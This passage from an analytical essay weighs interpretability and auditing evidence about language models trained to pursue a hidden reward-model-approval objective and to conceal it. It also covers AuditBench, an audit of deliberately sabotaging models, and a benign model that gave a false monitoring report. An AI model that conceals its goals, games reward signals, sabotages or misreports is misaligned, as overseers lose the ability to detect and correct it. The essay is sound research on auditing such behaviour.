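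So if separate habits are the truth and the held-out behaviours appeared anyway, a broad habit is a likely reason, and the other two results are no longer so surprising. Suppose the probability of finding the feature then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 under separate habits, and the probability of a successful suppression rises from 0.1 to 0.4 under both rivals. The products fall to 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 and 4 × 1 × 1.5 = 6, and the general objective gets

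1 / (1 + 1/12 + 1/6) = 0.80

The three results are the same as before. The probability that they are all wrong has risen from 5% to 20% only because one cause can now produce several of them.

A feature is weaker evidence when researchers searched many candidates to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues chose feature 30277 in Llama after looking through 20 candidates. If each candidate had a 5% chance of seeming relevant by accident, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Finding one would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6. The real ratio is probably higher, because 30277 is active on several quite different biases and on the synthetic documents, and few features would match both by accident. But it still depends on the chance of finding any such feature in the search, rather than the chance that this particular one would behave as it does.

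### Llama's two answers about generalization

Llama acted on held-out biases more often after preference training, but it hardly favoured new preferences that a news article attributed to reward models. These results don't look contradictory if they test different claims.

Llama might act on the five held-out biases because it has a general aim of winning approval, or because it remembers what the Oxford study describes and acts on that without aiming at approval. All five biases are in the study, so both explanations predict that Llama will act on them. The likelihood ratio between the explanations is therefore about 1, and more questions about the same five biases wouldn't change it.

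The news articles do help distinguish a remembered list from a general aim. Suppose a model with a remembered list would show little or no gap 80% of the time, and a model with a general aim would do so 40% of the time. The second figure is as high as 40% because a model with a general aim might assume that reward models share the academic reviewer's tastes, or might avoid the whole subject because of its concealment training. Llama's result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, which changes even odds to 2 to 1 against the general aim. If a better version of the test, with the two parties' preferences opposed, reduced the 40% to 10%, the same result would make the odds 8 to 1 against.

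These numbers are also illustrative, but the weight of a failed test does depend on how well the test detects the objective when it is there, and nobody has measured that for the news articles. It is reasonable to conclude that Llama's behaviour counts against narrow habits and, more weakly, against a general aim. Haiku's gap on the same test favours a general aim over a list, although the gap is modest.

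### Direct routes and constant features

Haiku's one-word answer about soup seems to be only weak evidence against a general objective. Most of the push towards "chocolate" bypasses the reward-model features, but such a direct route is likely under a general objective too. Training repeatedly rewarded chocolate, and a shortcut from recipes to chocolate earns that reward whether or not the network also has a general aim. Similarly, people who take up cycling to work for their health will, after a few years, get on the bicycle without thinking about their health. If the probability of a direct route is 0.95 under separate habits and 0.7 under a general objective, finding one multiplies the odds of a general objective over separate habits by about 0.74, which is a small shift towards habits.

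The unrewarded verse should count for more than the chocolate in deciding whether Haiku has a general aim, because no reward taught Haiku to write it as a separate habit. The chocolate matters more for predicting what would happen if a developer removed that aim, since Haiku might still add chocolate to soup recipes.

The features that are active in nearly every chat pose a similar puzzle, because Haiku shows any particular bias only sometimes. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring a planted behaviour on prompts that contain its trigger and on matched prompts that don't. They trained medical models with demographic biases, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and their matched cases differ only in whether that detail appears. For Haiku, a matched pair might be a request for a poem about Paris and a request for a paragraph about Paris. The main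 Oxford-study feature would presumably be active in both, so its activity alone could not explain why only the poem gets a verse.

A constant signal might, however, explain why behaviours spill over into other contexts. In the documents, the reminder to vote belongs to political discussions, yet Haiku gave one in more than half of its continuations about law schools. That is less surprising if the whole list of biases is always available to the model than if the model has a narrow habit triggered by politics. Training doesn't have to cause spillover. Szablewski and colleagues tried to keep their models' quirks within the intended contexts, and the quirks appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers elsewhere and never in more than 1%. One question about law schools is weak evidence, but matched prompts for all 52 biases would show how often Haiku's behaviours appear without their triggers.

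The constant activity itself does little to distinguish an objective from knowledge, because training on documents alone can also produce it. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned false facts about cakes from documents. The models scored only 75% to 78% on a scale where 100% means no sign of the subject remains.

### Suppressing a shared feature to remove unrewarded behaviour

The best piece of evidence about Haiku meets all three criteria. When researchers suppressed the reward-model features, the model wrote fewer verses about its poems and fewer reminders to call 9-1-1. Training had rewarded neither behaviour, so the model is unlikely to have learned each as a separate habit. Suppression changed what the model wrote, which counts against the view that the features only hold knowledge the model doesn't use. Because the same group of features affected both behaviours, two unrelated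 causes are a less natural explanation.

I would give this evidence more weight than a high rate on the held-out biases or an active feature, because each of those has an easy alternative explanation. It still lacks a control for general damage to the model, and it comes from one prompt for each of the two behaviours.

A more serious problem is that a remembered list predicts the same result, because the model may need those features just to recall the list. Suppose the remembered list joins the other three hypotheses as an equally probable starting point, and predicts all three results as well as the general objective does. With the adjusted numbers from the worked example, the probability of a general objective is

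1 / (1 + 1 + 1/12 + 1/6) ≈ 0.44

and the remembered list gets the same. The earlier 80% was the probability of a general objective only among the explanations on the table.

Likelihood ratios can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. In *AuditBench*, one model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this change directly, but the investigating agents compared that evidence with the wrong explanations, took the enthusiasm for sycophancy, and missed the planted behaviour.

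More suppression experiments of the same kind would reduce the worry that suppression changes behaviour by damaging the model, but they wouldn't help show whether the model has an aim or a list of learned behaviours. That requires a test where the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as giving the model new information that reverses what reward models supposedly score highly.

### What one positive case cannot supply

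For a detection method that returns a yes or a no, the likelihood ratio of a yes is

hit rate / false-alarm rate

Testing a detection method on a model with a planted objective helps estimate the method's hit rate, but one model provides very little information. Haiku came from a single training run, so even if its objective is exactly what the researchers intended, a method that finds it might miss the same objective in another model. The false-alarm rate has to be measured on models without the objective.

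Models without a planted behaviour are rare in this research. All 56 models in AuditBench have one, so its success rates include no cases where the right answer is that nothing was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also left the original model's own quirks in place, so an auditing agent could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. The environments in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* likewise use target models in which researchers have implanted something concerning.

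The audit by Treutlein and colleagues is a welcome exception because two of its five models were benign. Bowman, the human auditor, put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. The benign models still aroused some suspicion. One gave a clearly false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system.

Two tests without a false alarm are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in two tests is (1 − f)², which stays above 5% until f reaches about 78%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to clear 59 benign models without a mistake.

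The choice of benign models also affects the result. The automated scores and summary clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the benign models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out against the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models also scored significantly worse than that version, so a threshold based on it could have falsely flagged both of them.

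Neither benign model was a good control for the most important rival explanation. Both had been trained on internal Anthropic information, and one also on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. For reward-model sycophancy, the useful control is a model that has learned about the Oxford study but doesn't pursue approval. The original Llama, the control in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, can't serve this purpose because it wasn't trained on the documents about the study.

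The Llama replication provides a closer control. Anthropic published separate checkpoints for its training stages, which Hoffend used in *When are concealment features learned*, and the earliest was trained on the documents but not rewarded for acting on them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that automated questioning, user persona sampling and third person sampling all worked on this document-only model as well as on the preference-trained one. If the document-only model only learned about the biases, it had no objective to reveal, and these results were false alarms, although the paper describes the methods as revealing the objective. A confession of this kind would then be about as likely from a model that had only learned about the biases as from one that had the objective, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

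The checkpoint isn't a perfect control, because reading about how AI systems behave can make a model behave that way. A better control would be the document-trained model after further training that rewarded ordinary good answers, with normal recipes and no verses, until it stopped acting on the biases. Reversing the original preference pairs would be risky, because the model might learn to do the opposite of what the study describes. It would then still be using the study's list of biases, and a method that flagged it might be right.

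Nearly all the evidence about Haiku comes from Anthropic, the company that built it. Marks and Treutlein, who developed the model, also co-wrote the Llama replication and the audit of the saboteurs. Studies from one laboratory tend to share tools, assumptions and choices about which examples to publish, so they are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Outsiders also can't repeat the suppression experiments on Haiku. Anthropic's involvement is no reason to suspect the results, and its researchers report many of the unfavourable ones themselves.

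The closest parallel from another company is OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which found a "misaligned persona" feature that controls a model's broad misbehaviour after narrow training on wrong answers. This makes it more plausible that one feature can drive many behaviours that training didn't target, but it doesn't test what Haiku's features do.

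### An objective, a list or a character

A realist about goals can point to the suppression experiments. One group of internal features contributed to a verse, an emergency reminder and a reminder to vote, which have little in common except that the Oxford study lists them. If an internal structure helps produce such varied behaviours, and weakening it weakens them all, it seems wrong to call it a mere summary of the behaviour.

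A reductionist can accept all of this and still object to the word "objective". The chocolate behavior mostly has its own route in the network. Suppression made the verse rarer but didn't eliminate it, as one would expect if several dispositions contribute. The shared structure may be a learned list that the network uses when it writes as the Assistant, with the topic determining which entry applies. In that case, nothing in the network would represent approval as a goal.

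The graded effects seem to me the weakest part of the reductionist case, because real causes often have partial effects and the researchers may not have found every relevant feature. The argument from the list is much stronger, but even a list can become something like an objective if the model keeps it up to date. If a model reads that reward models have a new preference, adds it to the list and acts on it, and drops an old entry when it learns that reward models no longer have that preference, then it is tracking reward models' preferences. The two sides would then disagree about little more than the name. Haiku's response to the news articles is some evidence that it can add entries, but nobody has tested whether it drops them.

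Another reading, based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, is that the goal belongs to the Assistant character and not to the network. This fits well with Haiku's main feature, which chat formatting activates. It also fits well with how chat models generally behave outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a code file and continued the file.

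Marks and colleagues don't claim that the character explains everything, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature behind a mask, that has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other end, it is an "operating system" that runs the character as a neutral simulation. Between them is the "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to portray and might thereby pursue a goal that none of the characters has.

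The router would change what it means to say that the model conceals its objective. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know about them, whenever they come up. Llama's concealment training might have taught it to make a similar switch. When a user asks about its odd habits, the network may portray an assistant that has never heard of the Oxford study and so isn't concealing anything.

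Evidence from outside the Assistant's turn doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the network or to the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that would cause mass harm. Although the model was writing the user's words, it continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the result that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. Across variations of the test, the pretrained version usually showed no clear preference. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits leak into other text. Either explanation could also account for Llama's continued concealment in ordinary prose.

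Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect. Features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it develops later, so researchers may find mostly evidence that favours the character-based view. This concern applies to Haiku, whose transcoder learned its features from text without chats. If later training also created something that appears only in chats and resembles nothing in the documents, the transcoder would probably have missed it.
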